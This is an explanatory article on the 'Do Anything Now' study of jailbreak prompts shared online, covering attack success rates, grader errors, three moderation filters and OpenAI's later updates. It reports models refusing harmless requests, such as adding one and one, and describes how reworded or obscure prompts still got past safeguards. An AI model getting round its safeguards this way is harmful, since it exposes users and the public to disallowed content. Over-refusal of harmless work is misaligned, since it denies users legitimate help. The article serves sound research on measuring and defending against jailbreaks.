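# What Xinyue Shen's "Do Anything Now" study found about safeguards against jailbreak prompts

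## How the study measured whether a safeguard worked

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that jailbreak prompts copied from the internet could make the main chatbots of early 2023 answer most of a set of questions that OpenAI's rules disallowed or restricted. Three add-on filters stopped few of those answers. OpenAI released a model update in November 2023 that blocked most of the copied prompts, but reworded versions could still get past it.

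Xinyue Shen, the first author, is a doctoral researcher at CISPA, a German research centre for information security in Saarbrücken. The co-authors are Zeyuan Chen, Michael Backes and Yang Zhang, also at CISPA, and Yun Shen of the data-storage company NetApp. They posted a first version in August 2023 and revised it in May 2024 for the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. The final version, *Do Anything Now* (2024), covers about twice as many jailbreak prompts and one more model.

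A large language model learns from huge quantities of text to continue whatever text a user gives it, but nothing in that process teaches it to refuse a request. Vendors therefore add safety training, most often by having people rate the model's answers and then training it further towards the answers they preferred, including refusals. The model's resulting resistance to harmful requests is a built-in safeguard. An external safeguard is a separate filter that checks the user's input, the model's output or both, and blocks what it classes as harmful. A jailbreak prompt is text that a user adds to a request to make the model answer a question it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have written many such prompts themselves or generated them with software. Shen and the co-authors instead studied prompts "in the wild", collected from places where users share them. Anyone can paste these prompts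 into a chat window without technical skill.

### The prompts and the questions

For the final version, the researchers collected 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreak prompts, between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, among them Reddit forums, Discord chat servers and prompt-sharing websites. Collection for the first version ended in May 2023 with 6,387 prompts, including 666 jailbreak prompts. The researchers separated jailbreak prompts from the rest largely by the tags users had attached to their own posts, so for the first version three people independently relabelled 200 prompts from each group. Their agreement was 0.925 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

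Many jailbreak prompts are edited copies of one another. The researchers scored each pair by how few single-character edits it takes to turn one text into the other, then linked the pairs that scored above 0.5. They ran a clustering algorithm on the resulting network and found 131 prompt communities. The tests used five prompts from each of 11 communities, so the published averages cover only 55 prompts from the collection.

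The questions came from OpenAI's usage policy. The authors took 13 scenarios from it, ranging from illegal activity, malware and fraud to political lobbying and legal, financial and health advice, and left out child sexual abuse. They gave GPT-4 the policy's description of each scenario and asked for 30 questions that it could not answer under that policy. Then they reviewed the questions by hand for relevance. Since a model may answer the same question differently each time, they put every combination of question and prompt to it five times:

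13 scenarios × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 11 communities × 5 prompts = 107,250 samples per model.

The first version used three prompts from each of eight communities, which gives 46,800.

### Three success rates

An attempt counted as successful if the response answered the forbidden question. Refusals did not count, and neither did replies that only discussed the subject, such as explaining what a botnet is when asked how to build one. Shen and colleagues used these judgements to compute three figures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of successful attempts, averaged over all the jailbreak prompts tested. The baseline rate (ASR-B) is the share of forbidden questions that the model answers with no jailbreak prompt. The best-prompt rate (ASR-Max) is the attack success rate of the most effective prompt.

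Without a jailbreak prompt, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, answered in about 800 of 1,950 attempts (390 questions, each asked five times), a baseline rate of 0.410. Jailbreak prompts raised the average rate to 0.685, and the best prompt reached 0.998, failing about four times in 1,950. The increase was larger for the Illegal Activity questions alone. The baseline for those was 0.053, or 8 answers in 150 attempts. The average with a jailbreak prompt was 0.517, and the best prompt succeeded every time.

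For judging risk, the success rate of the best prompt matters more than the average. A user needs only one prompt that works, and on JailbreakChat, one of the websites the study collected prompts from, users voted on which ones worked.

The other models followed a similar pattern, with one exception. The first version reported these averages:

| Model (vendor) | Baseline rate | Attack success rate | Best-prompt rate |
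|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0.410 | 0.708 | 0.994 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.442 | 0.689 | 0.999 |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 0.597 | 0.655 | 0.890 |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 0.477 | 0.648 | 0.895 |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.941 |

The final version of the study added a sixth model, Google's PaLM 2. The gap between the baseline and the other two rates shows how far a safeguard failed. Unlike the other models, Dolly answered nearly everything from the start, and its makers gave it no training from human feedback, so its high attack success rate is weak evidence about the effect of jailbreak prompts. Vicuna also had no such training, but its makers trained it on 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT, and it seems to have picked up some of ChatGPT's reluctance to answer.

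The study counts each attempt separately. Other studies count a safeguard as having failed on a question if any one of several attempts succeeds, which produces higher figures from the same behaviour. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's Illegal Activity baseline of 0.053 would become about 0.24 with five attempts, assuming every question was equally likely to be answered. The five repeats therefore did not inflate the study's rates, but those rates understate what a user can get by asking again. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 a hundred times each, a fairly strict grader found at least one successful answer to half of them.

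### Whether the questions called for a refusal

Even without a jailbreak prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the attempts on political lobbying, 80.0% on financial advice and 78.0% on legal opinion. One of the financial questions asks how to divide savings among retirement accounts, and one of the legal questions asks how to write a will that keeps inheritance tax low. OpenAI's policy restricted services that offered tailored advice "without a qualified person reviewing the information", but it did not forbid financial or legal subjects outright, so a model that answers these questions has not obviously failed.

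The overall rise of 0.30 understates how much jailbreak prompts weakened the safeguard on plainly harmful questions. In six of the 13 scenarios (illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violation), GPT-3.5 mostly refused without a jailbreak prompt, with a mean baseline of 0.09. The first version's figures for those six average 0.61 with jailbreak prompts. In the other seven scenarios, where there was hardly any safeguard to begin with, the mean rose only from 0.69 to 0.79.

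The first version also called political lobbying the scenario most vulnerable to jailbreaking because the best prompt's success rate averaged 97.9% across the five models. That rate is a poor basis for the claim, since the same models had answered 92% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak prompt.

Some jailbreak prompts lowered the success rate. On political lobbying, GPT-3.5's average fell from 0.967 to 0.908, and ChatGLM's from 1.000 to 0.875. In 11 of the first version's 65 pairings of model and scenario, the average with jailbreak prompts was below the baseline. A likely reason is that a jailbreak prompt can worsen the answer to a question the model would have answered without it. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran 37 jailbreak methods on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would answer without a jailbreak,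 so any difference between the methods had to come from the quality of its answers. The methods best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

Souly and colleagues also criticised the questions themselves. They built their own benchmark partly from existing sets and kept only 35 of the 390 questions from *Do Anything Now*. They singled out one that asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists none. They removed whole categories (unlawful practice, government or politics, and lobbying) because models almost always answered such questions without a jailbreak. The filter was severe, so the other 355 questions were not necessarily worthless. They excluded a question if it resembled one already chosen or if any one of nine models answered it, and most of those models were newer than the ones Shen had tested.

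The problem recurred in later work. Shen also co-authored *JailbreakRadar* (2024), which used a new set of 160 questions and had two people check that each one violated its category. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) checked that set's ten questions on political activities against OpenAI's policy and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly permitted. Baseline rates for the full set ranged from 0.31 to 0.52, and they asked whether such high rates meant that the models were unsafe or that the test did not measure safety.

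Keeping the advice questions still has some merit. *GuidedBench* (2025), another benchmark, includes medical, financial and legal advice because unqualified answers can harm people's health or finances, but it puts those questions in an additional set. Shen and colleagues' headline average would have been easier to interpret if they had done the same, though readers can separate out the advice questions using the results for each scenario.

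### Whether the grader was right

With 107,250 responses per model, the authors also had to automate the judging. They used ChatGLM, a small open model that was also one of the models being tested, to classify whether each response answered its question. To check its judgments, the authors labelled 400 random samples by hand. At first ChatGLM classified almost every response as an answer, and its accuracy against their labels was only 0.605. Putting 15 worked examples before each case raised its accuracy to 0.898. They chose 15 because it gave the highest accuracy in this comparison, so the figure may slightly overstate how accurate ChatGLM was.

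The published precision (0.909) and recall (0.924) make it possible to reconstruct roughly what went wrong. Of about 242 real answers in the sample ChatGLM missed 18, and of about 158 non-answers it accepted 22, or 14 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what such errors do to a success rate. Let α be the true rate, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failures that it takes for successes. Then

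expected measured rate = tα + f(1 − α).

With t = 0.92 and f = 0.14, a measured average of 0.685 corresponds to a true average of about 0.69, which is nearly the same. But with those values the formula cannot produce a rate below 0.14 or above 0.92, and the study reports rates of 0.053 and 0.998. ChatGLM's errors must therefore have depended on the kind of response it was classifying. It presumably classified flat refusals more accurately than long replies in the voice of an invented character. That would make the baseline rates more reliable than the rates with jailbreak prompts, and the comparison between them less exact than three decimal places suggest. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a grader with 80 percent accuracy on two equally safe systems scores one at 0.46 and the other at 0.60.

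A response can also answer a question without being useful. Souly and colleagues list *Do Anything Now* among the many papers that record success only as yes or no. Their own grader gives zero for a refusal and otherwise scores how specific and convincing the answer is. They compared it and seven other graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. A search for stock refusal phrases overstated success by 0.484 on average, and a model asked only whether the response was a refusal overstated it by 0.354. Their own grader was off by 0.012. These errors do not carry over directly to ChatGLM, which was not in the comparison and was asked a more demanding question than whether the response was a refusal.

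The choice of grader can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages. Its success rate was 96.0 percent when responses were graded by searching for refusal phrases, but 2.7 percent with a grader that followed Souly's scoring instructions. Many of the supposed successes were responses that only translated the request back into English. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six grading methods on the same underlying model, and their agreement with human labels still differed substantially.

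The best prompt's success rate of 0.998 is good evidence that GPT-3.5 almost never refused with that prompt. It is much weaker evidence of how many answers would have helped someone do harm, because neither the labels from ChatGLM nor the 400 hand labels measured that.

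## What three external filters stopped

Shen and colleagues also tested whether an external safeguard could catch the answers that GPT-3.5's training failed to prevent. They tried OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the OpenChatKit moderation model and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. In the paper's final version, OpenAI's filter did best, but it lowered the average attack success rate only from 0.685 to 0.594.

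Each filter ran alongside the same GPT-3.5 snapshot, dated 1 March 2023. A successful attempt no longer counted if the filter blocked it, so the reduction in the attack success rate is the share of all attempts in which the filter stopped an answer to a forbidden question. Blocking a refusal did not change this figure. Nor did a tendency to block harmless requests, because the tests used only forbidden questions.

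### How each filter worked

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free online service that takes a text from a developer and returns a set of scores and a verdict. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* presented it as a check for text that is sexual, hateful or violent, or that promotes self-harm. According to *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI built it by replacing the last layer of a small GPT model with eight classifiers, one for each category of harm. By the time of Shen's tests the endpoint had 11 categories, and it flagged a text that violated any of them. Shen and colleagues sent it the chatbot's response and treated a flag as a block, though the endpoint does not block anything itself. OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy,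 not as automatic decisions.

Most of the work in building such a classifier is finding examples to train it on. When Markov and colleagues drew texts at random from OpenAI's traffic, only 3.4 percent fell into any harmful category. They raised that share to about 40 percent by picking texts that an earlier version of the classifier had scored as harmful or was unsure about. They measured the classifier's performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that finds every harmful text without a false alarm. Even on the kind of material it was meant for, performance varied widely by category. On their public test set, the classifier scored 0.970 for sexual content, 0.797 for hateful content, 0.737 for violence and 0.619 for harassment.

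The AI company Together built the OpenChatKit moderation model by further training a language model, GPT-JT-6B, on labelled conversations. It grades a text on five levels: casual, possibly needs caution, probably needs caution, needs caution, and needs intervention. Shen and colleagues gave it both the question and the response. Following Together's documentation, they blocked the exchange only if the model graded either one "needs intervention", so an answer graded "needs caution" still reached the user. A stricter cut-off would have stopped more answers, and presumably more harmless conversations.

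NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit for adding rules to a chatbot. Before the chatbot responds, the toolkit sends the user's input to a second language model, the guard model, to check whether it breaks the usage policy. If the guard model answers yes, the toolkit rejects the request. Otherwise the chatbot responds, with no further jailbreak check. In Shen's tests, the guard model was the same GPT-3.5 snapshot as the chatbot, so GPT-3.5 had to judge text written to mislead GPT-3.5. Judging a request is a different task from answering it, and a model can fail at one and succeed at the other, but this guard model had no training that the chatbot lacked.

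### The results

On average, 685 of every 1,000 attempts with a jailbreak prompt succeeded without a filter. That number fell to about 594 with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, 655 with OpenChatKit's model and 666 with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. OpenAI's filter thus stopped about 13 percent of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, OpenChatKit's 4 percent and NVIDIA's 3 percent.

The first version had put the filters in a different order:

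| Filter | Average reduction, first version (from 0.708) | Average reduction, final version (from 0.685) | Best-prompt reduction, first version (from 0.994) | Best-prompt reduction, final version (from 0.994) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.032 | 0.091 | 0.056 | 0.431 |
| OpenChatKit moderation model | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

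The only large reduction in the table is for OpenAI's endpoint, which lowered the best prompt's success rate by 0.431 but still left it at 0.563. If every attempt had that same independent chance, a user who asked twice would get an answer about 81 percent of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since the endpoint is likely to flag answers to the same questions repeatedly.

The final version also reports what the filters did when there was no jailbreak prompt. GPT-3.5 then answered 410 of 1,000 attempts. OpenAI's endpoint removed 2 of those answers, OpenChatKit's model 22 and NeMo Guardrails 18. This is a poor result for NeMo Guardrails, which is designed to detect jailbreak prompts but removed almost as many answers without one as with one (19). OpenAI's endpoint passed nearly all of GPT-3.5's replies to plain questions, and flagged far more once a jailbreak prompt had changed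 the replies.

### Why the two versions disagree

OpenAI's endpoint reduced the best prompt's success rate by 0.056 in the earlier version of the paper and by 0.431 in the final version. Shen and colleagues do not explain the increase. The best prompt's success rates before filtering are identical in the two versions, averaging 0.994, although the final version gives 0.998 elsewhere. The researchers therefore seem to have reused the old best-prompt responses for the filter tests. If so, the endpoint classified the same text differently.

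An update to OpenAI's moderation model may explain the change. On 25 January 2024, between the two versions of the study, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) introduced text-moderation-007, which the company described as its most robust moderation model so far. Developers usually request a moderation model under a standing name, such as "latest" or "stable", and OpenAI pointed both names to the new model. Code that used either name would have run a different classifier after that date. OpenAI published no measurements with the announcement, so it does not show whether the new model was different enough to account for the change.

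The OpenChatKit results lend this explanation some support. Together released its model openly, so a researcher's downloaded copy doesn't change, and its reduction on the best prompt barely moved, from 0.025 to 0.031. The result did change for OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which OpenAI could update remotely. Shen's team may still have changed how they used the endpoint, and outsiders can no longer easily check. OpenAI's *text-moderation* model page lists only one dated snapshot, text-moderation-007, and marks it as deprecated.

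The averages are harder to compare because the final version used 55 jailbreak prompts and the first used 24. OpenAI's average reduction rose from 0.032 to 0.091, but the extra 0.375 on the best prompt accounts for only about 0.007 of that rise, since it is one prompt among 55. The rest must come from a changed endpoint, the new prompts, or both. OpenChatKit's average reduction fell by almost half, from 0.058 to 0.030, which suggests that the added prompts were harder for at least one of the filters.

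For NeMo Guardrails, both versions report the same average reduction in every scenario, to three decimal places. New tests on more than twice as many prompts would not produce identical figures. The authors probably carried the old ones over. If so, the final version's 0.019 describes the 24 earlier prompts and is not strictly comparable with the 0.091 and 0.030 beside it. The practical conclusion is the same, since the reduction is tiny compared with either starting rate.

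A test of a hosted filter evaluates only the model the vendor was running at the time. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation endpoint and that rules based on its scores may need recalibration.

### Whether the training data explain the weak results

Shen and colleagues attribute the filters' weakness partly to their training data, which do not cover all 13 forbidden scenarios. OpenAI's classifier learned mainly from texts about sex, hate, harassment and violence. It had no category for malware or fraud, and none for legal, financial or health advice. The first version's results by scenario show how the filters differed:

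| Scenario | Attack success rate without a filter | Reduction, OpenAI | Reduction, OpenChatKit | Reduction, NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.606 | 0.086 | 0.171 | 0.029 |
| Pornography | 0.840 | 0.082 | 0.012 | −0.004 |
| Hate speech | 0.581 | 0.070 | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Privacy violation | 0.622 | 0.017 | 0.108 | 0.031 |
| Fraud | 0.650 | 0.010 | 0.086 | 0.024 |
| Malware | 0.664 | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.031 |
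| Political lobbying | 0.908 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.001 |

These are averages over the first version's jailbreak prompts. The negative value means slightly more attempts at pornography questions succeeded with NeMo Guardrails than without it. A filter that only blocks answers cannot raise the number of successes, so the NeMo figures seem to come from newly generated answers, which vary slightly between runs.

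OpenAI's endpoint follows the pattern that "Do Anything Now" describes. Its reductions average 0.079 in the three scenarios closest to its categories (physical harm, pornography and hate speech) and 0.018 in the other ten. The difference is larger for the best prompt. The endpoint blocked 40 of 150 answers about pornography and 21 of 150 about hate speech, but only one of 150 about illegal activity.

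Markov and colleagues had independent evidence that training data matter this much. Their classifier scored 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's real traffic when they trained it only on public text collections, and 0.621 when they added synthetic examples and labelled samples of that traffic. They also found that their classifier and a rival from Google each did best on data labelled according to its own definitions of harm.

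Missing categories cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's endpoint let through most of what it was supposed to catch even in the scenarios that suited it best. It stopped about 14 percent of the successful answers on physical harm, 12 percent on hate speech and 10 percent on pornography. One likely reason is a mismatch between the categories and the forbidden questions. Markov and colleagues define violence as content that depicts physical violence or shows support for it. A forbidden question usually asks for information, and calmly worded instructions can be dangerous without depicting or supporting violence. OpenAI later filled part of this gap. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a replacement built on GPT-4o in September of that year, four months after the final version of the study, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records that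 the new model added two harm categories. The guide now lists an "illicit" category for advice or instructions on how to commit illicit acts.

The results by prompt community also count against an explanation based on subject matter alone. The first version used the same questions for every community, yet the reduction by OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.001 for the "Basic" community to 0.122 for the "Opposite" community. The wording of the jailbreak prompts must have changed the answers in a way that the classifier detected.

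Shen and colleagues suggest that the "Opposite" prompts were easier to catch because they produce more toxic language, but this explains only part of the pattern. A Google tool for rating toxicity classed over 10 percent of the responses to "Opposite" prompts as toxic, against 1 percent for "Basic". It classed over 20 percent as toxic for another community, "Toxic", yet OpenAI's endpoint achieved a reduction of only 0.056 there.

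The results by community are less reliable for NeMo Guardrails. They average 0.032, while the results by scenario average 0.019. Each community and each scenario contributed the same number of attempts, so the two averages should match, and at least one set of figures must contain an error.

The paper's explanation fits the final version's best-prompt results worst, because OpenAI's endpoint made its largest reductions there in health, legal and financial advice, for which it had no category. The style of the answers may be responsible. Some jailbreak prompts tell the model to swear or be abusive, and a classifier for harassment or violence can react to that whatever the question. In an example from the first version, a user asks how to treat joint pain, and the model swears and suggests cutting off both arms, which a violence filter could reasonably flag. This would explain why the endpoint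 flagged advice, but not why it flagged advice more often than hate speech, where both the style and the subject should have triggered it.

### The missing test on harmless requests

Shen and colleagues did not measure a false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks. A reduction in the attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a filter is good, since a filter that blocked every message would reduce the rate to zero. The larger reduction by OpenAI's endpoint in the final version could come from a better classifier or from one that flags more messages of all kinds.

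Even a low false positive rate can matter, because most requests are harmless. Markov and colleagues' random sample of OpenAI's traffic implies that about 34 of every 1,000 texts are harmful. A filter that wrongly blocked 5 percent of the other 966 would stop about 48 harmless texts, which is more than all 34 harmful ones.

Their paper also reports that an earlier version of the classifier labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. They added 69,000 constructed examples to teach the model that neither the name of a group nor a negative word is hateful on its own. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. According to OpenAI's guide, the current endpoint can also wrongly flag a refusal that discusses harmful content.

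The study could have tested whether the filters also blocked ordinary users, since its final collection included 13,735 regular prompts that people had shared for ordinary purposes. The test would have been demanding, because some regular prompts were close in meaning to the jailbreak prompts. The similarity often came from asking ChatGPT to play a character in a game, so a filter that stopped jailbreak prompts by reacting to role-play would have blocked these regular prompts as well.

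The closest thing to such a test is the set of attempts without a jailbreak prompt. Many of those answers were to the questions on advice and lobbying, and a sensible filter would let most of them through. OpenAI's endpoint removed only 2 answers per 1,000 attempts, which suggests it rarely flagged plainly worded text on everyday subjects. OpenChatKit's model and NeMo Guardrails removed about ten times as many, but the averages don't show how many of those answers were harmful.

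## How OpenAI's model updates changed the results

OpenAI's own update to GPT-3.5 did far more against the jailbreak prompts than any of the three filters. Shen and colleagues put the same forbidden questions to three snapshots (dated, fixed releases) of the model from 2023. The average attack success rate hardly moved between March and June, then fell to 0.103 in the snapshot of 6 November. The team ran the 55 main prompts from its other tests and a random sample of 129 prompts from smaller communities:

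| Snapshot | Baseline rate | Attack success rate, main prompts | Best-prompt rate, main prompts | Attack success rate, other prompts | Best-prompt rate, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| 13 June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| 6 November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

On the November snapshot, 39 of the 55 main prompts, including those that had worked best before, succeeded in fewer than one attempt in ten. The most effective main prompt still got answers in 47.7 percent of attempts, but the same questions got answers in 41.6 percent of attempts without any jailbreak prompt. Some of the remaining successes may be grading errors.

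Some of the prompts were newer than the update. The test included the latest prompt from each of the 11 large communities, and five of those prompts date from after 6 November.

### Why the authors suspected a hidden safeguard

Without a jailbreak prompt, GPT-3.5 refused no more of the forbidden questions in November than in March, which suggests that OpenAI had not made it stricter about the questions themselves. The share it answered rose by 0.006, or about 12 answers in 1,950 attempts, which chance could easily produce. With a jailbreak prompt attached, the November snapshot answered only about a quarter as many questions as it did without one, so something in the prompt, rather than the question, was causing most of the refusals.

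Shen and colleagues then attached the disabled prompts to harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 equals, and the model still refused to answer. They concluded that OpenAI might have added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. In their closing discussion, they seem to treat it as a detector that checks a message before the model answers.

The baseline rate is an average over 13 scenarios, which weakens this reasoning. More refusals on malware could have cancelled out fewer refusals on financial advice, and the study gives no breakdown by scenario for the later snapshots.

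Independent results make that unlikely. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, tested the June and November snapshots on 400 harmful requests. One of its attacks used a fixed set of human-written jailbreak prompts, credited to Shen's study. Their success rate fell from 24.5 percent in June to 2.8 percent in November. But when the requests came without a jailbreak prompt, the November model complied more often than the June one, with the success rate rising from 21.3 to 33.0 percent.

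Whatever OpenAI changed worked mainly against the kind of prompt that people copy from one another, and did much less against other kinds of attack. *HarmBench* includes three methods in which a second language model writes the attack. Their success rates ranged from 47 to 62 percent on the June snapshot and from 35 to 48 percent on the November one. Another automated method became slightly more successful.

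### A separate filter or further training

At least two changes could have produced this pattern. OpenAI could have placed a filter in front of the model that recognised jailbreak prompts and rejected the whole message, or it could have trained GPT-3.5 on examples of such prompts paired with refusals. In either case, the model would refuse a sum that came with a jailbreak prompt but answer plain questions as before.

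OpenAI's research shows that training can have these effects. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's, and a user's over text from websites and other tools. Some training examples told the model to become a character that will do anything. The researchers trained it to refuse when it could not ignore such a message and carry on.

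They left jailbreak prompts paired with harmful requests out of the training data to see whether the training would carry over to them. It did, and they reported that resistance to jailbreaks increased by over 30 percent. The trained model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that came with prompts from JailbreakChat. Both changes resemble what Shen's team saw in November. But the paper appeared in April 2024 and does not connect the method with the November snapshot, so it shows only that this kind of training could explain the results.

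*HarmBench* offers some further support for training as the explanation. It says that OpenAI's programming interface had no filters and that the results were therefore the model's own output, "to the best of our knowledge". This is weak evidence against an undisclosed filter, since outsiders might not know about one.

Some further tests could help to separate the explanations:

- **Running the June and November snapshots on the same day.** A filter covering OpenAI's whole service would block the prompts on both. If only the November snapshot refused, the cause would be its training or a filter attached to that snapshot alone.
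- **Comparing the wording and speed of refusals.** A filter that rejects a message before the model runs would probably return a fixed reply quickly. A trained model's refusals would tend to vary and sometimes mention the question. Neither sign is conclusive, because a model can learn a stock refusal and a service can disguise a filter's reply.
- **Running the model without OpenAI's service around it.** If it still refused the sum, training would be the cause. Outsiders could not do this because OpenAI supplied GPT-3.5 only as a service, but OpenAI could have settled the question by describing what it had changed.

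### The cost of refusing a harmless sum

Refusing to add one and one is a false positive because it prevents no harm. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also regarded this kind of refusal as a mistake. In their test with JailbreakChat prompts and harmless requests, they gave the model a better score when it did not refuse.

There is a case for accepting this drawback. Someone who pastes in a jailbreak prompt usually intends to get around the rules, and few people need one to ask a harmless question, such as an arithmetic problem. A vendor may prefer to refuse the whole message rather than rely on the model to classify the question correctly when it comes with text designed to get around its safeguards.

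The drawback is greater if the safeguard also blocks people with ordinary purposes, such as a forum moderator who might ask the model to summarise a suspicious prompt or a teacher who might ask it to explain how one works. Shen and colleagues did not report how the November snapshot handled the regular prompts in their collection, such as those for role-play, or give an overall refusal rate for harmless questions. Their example of the sum shows that the problem existed but not how many users it affected.

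### The prompts that still worked

The November snapshot was less effective against prompts from smaller communities. These prompts succeeded in 16.2 percent of attempts on average, and three of the 129 still succeeded in more than 80 percent. Two of those three came from Discord and one from FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website.

OpenAI may have had less chance to see these obscure prompts. On average, communities with fewer than nine prompts appeared in two of the study's sources and were shared by two user accounts, compared with seven sources and 24 accounts for larger communities. The safeguard still stopped most attempts with the obscure prompts, so it cannot have been just a list of the most popular texts. A user would have had to try many prompts that failed before finding one of the three exceptions, but once someone had found it, anyone could copy it.

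Small changes of wording also raised the highest success rate among the main prompts from 0.477 to as much as 0.857. This suggests that the safeguard depended heavily on familiar phrasing. It does not show whether the safeguard came from a filter or from training, because either can learn to recognise particular words but miss the same request when it is reworded.

### Other evidence on model updates

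The small change between March and June agrees with an earlier study. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each question plainly and again with the jailbreak prompt that had the most user votes on JailbreakChat, and labelled the responses by hand. These are the shares of questions that the models answered directly:

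| Model | Plain question, March | Plain question, June | With jailbreak prompt, March | With jailbreak prompt, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |

GPT-3.5 still had almost no defence against this prompt. GPT-4 resisted it much better, but it also became stricter about the plain questions, which GPT-3.5 had not done in November. The June update therefore seems to have made GPT-4 more cautious in general. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer, though they could not inspect it. GPT-4 also became more cautious about harmless subjects, answering only 22.1 percent of questions from public opinion polls, down from 97.6 percent. Their study tested only one jailbreak prompt, so it cannot show how GPT-4 handled others.

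Other vendors' services varied widely at the time. In *HarmBench*, the human-written prompts succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts on Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and 12.1 percent on Google's Gemini Pro. Both services had filters that the testers could not switch off, so it is unclear how much of the resistance came from the models.

Chatbots can also change while keeping the same name, as OpenAI's moderation endpoint did. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

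### What OpenAI has reported since

By 2025, OpenAI was publishing its own tests with known jailbreaks. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company inserted jailbreaks into requests for disallowed content and had automated graders check whether each response was unsafe. It based the test on StrongREJECT, the benchmark by Souly and colleagues. GPT-5 came in a faster version, gpt-5-main, and one that reasons before it answers, gpt-5-thinking. The company compared them with their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3. Its figures imply these shares of unsafe responses:

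| Type of request | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 6.3% | 6.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Violence | 4.5% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Sexual content | 3.9% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

These rates are far below those for GPT-3.5 in early 2023, but the tests measured different things. Shen's team counted even ordinary financial advice as a success, while OpenAI counted only responses that broke its policy. The known jailbreaks OpenAI tested may include techniques from research papers as well as prompts shared by users. The table also gives only average rates, not the rate for the most effective jailbreak. In Shen's November test, the best main prompt succeeded more than four times as often as the average one.

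OpenAI had also moved its training from outright refusals to "safe-completions", according to the GPT-5 card. This training rewards a model for being as helpful as it can without producing unsafe content, so it should reduce pointless refusals like the one for the sum. OpenAI argued that training focused on refusals works poorly when a prompt hides the user's intention.

New jailbreaks could still work on models that scored well against known ones. Several groups of researchers reported getting past GPT-5's safeguards after its release in August 2025, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*.

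Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced the test with one that uses simulated attackers who adapt their approach over a conversation, and it now reports the model's worst-case performance, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). This test is more demanding than pasting in an old prompt, but its results can't be added to the 2023 series.

OpenAI has also become more open about where its safeguards are. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, it lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers in the surrounding system, and later detection of misuse. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes Astra's greater resistance to new training methods, an explanation it did not give for GPT-3.5 in 2023. The figures cover only cyberattacks, where OpenAI had strengthened its protections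 because Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws.

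## What the authors advised developers and what has been done since

In the first version of the study, Shen and colleagues made three main recommendations to companies that run language models. The companies should train classifiers to recognise jailbreak prompts, using the prompt communities the study had found. They should add neglected kinds of harm to their filters' training data. They should watch private platforms, where more and more of the prompts seemed to originate.

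In the final version, nine months later, the authors wrote that no single measure would be enough. They urged developers to combine several defences, keep collecting new jailbreak prompts and testing models against them, and build defences that adapt as the prompts change. They offered their own framework, JailbreakHub, for the collecting and testing, and promised to update its dataset twice a year.

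### Where the prompts came from

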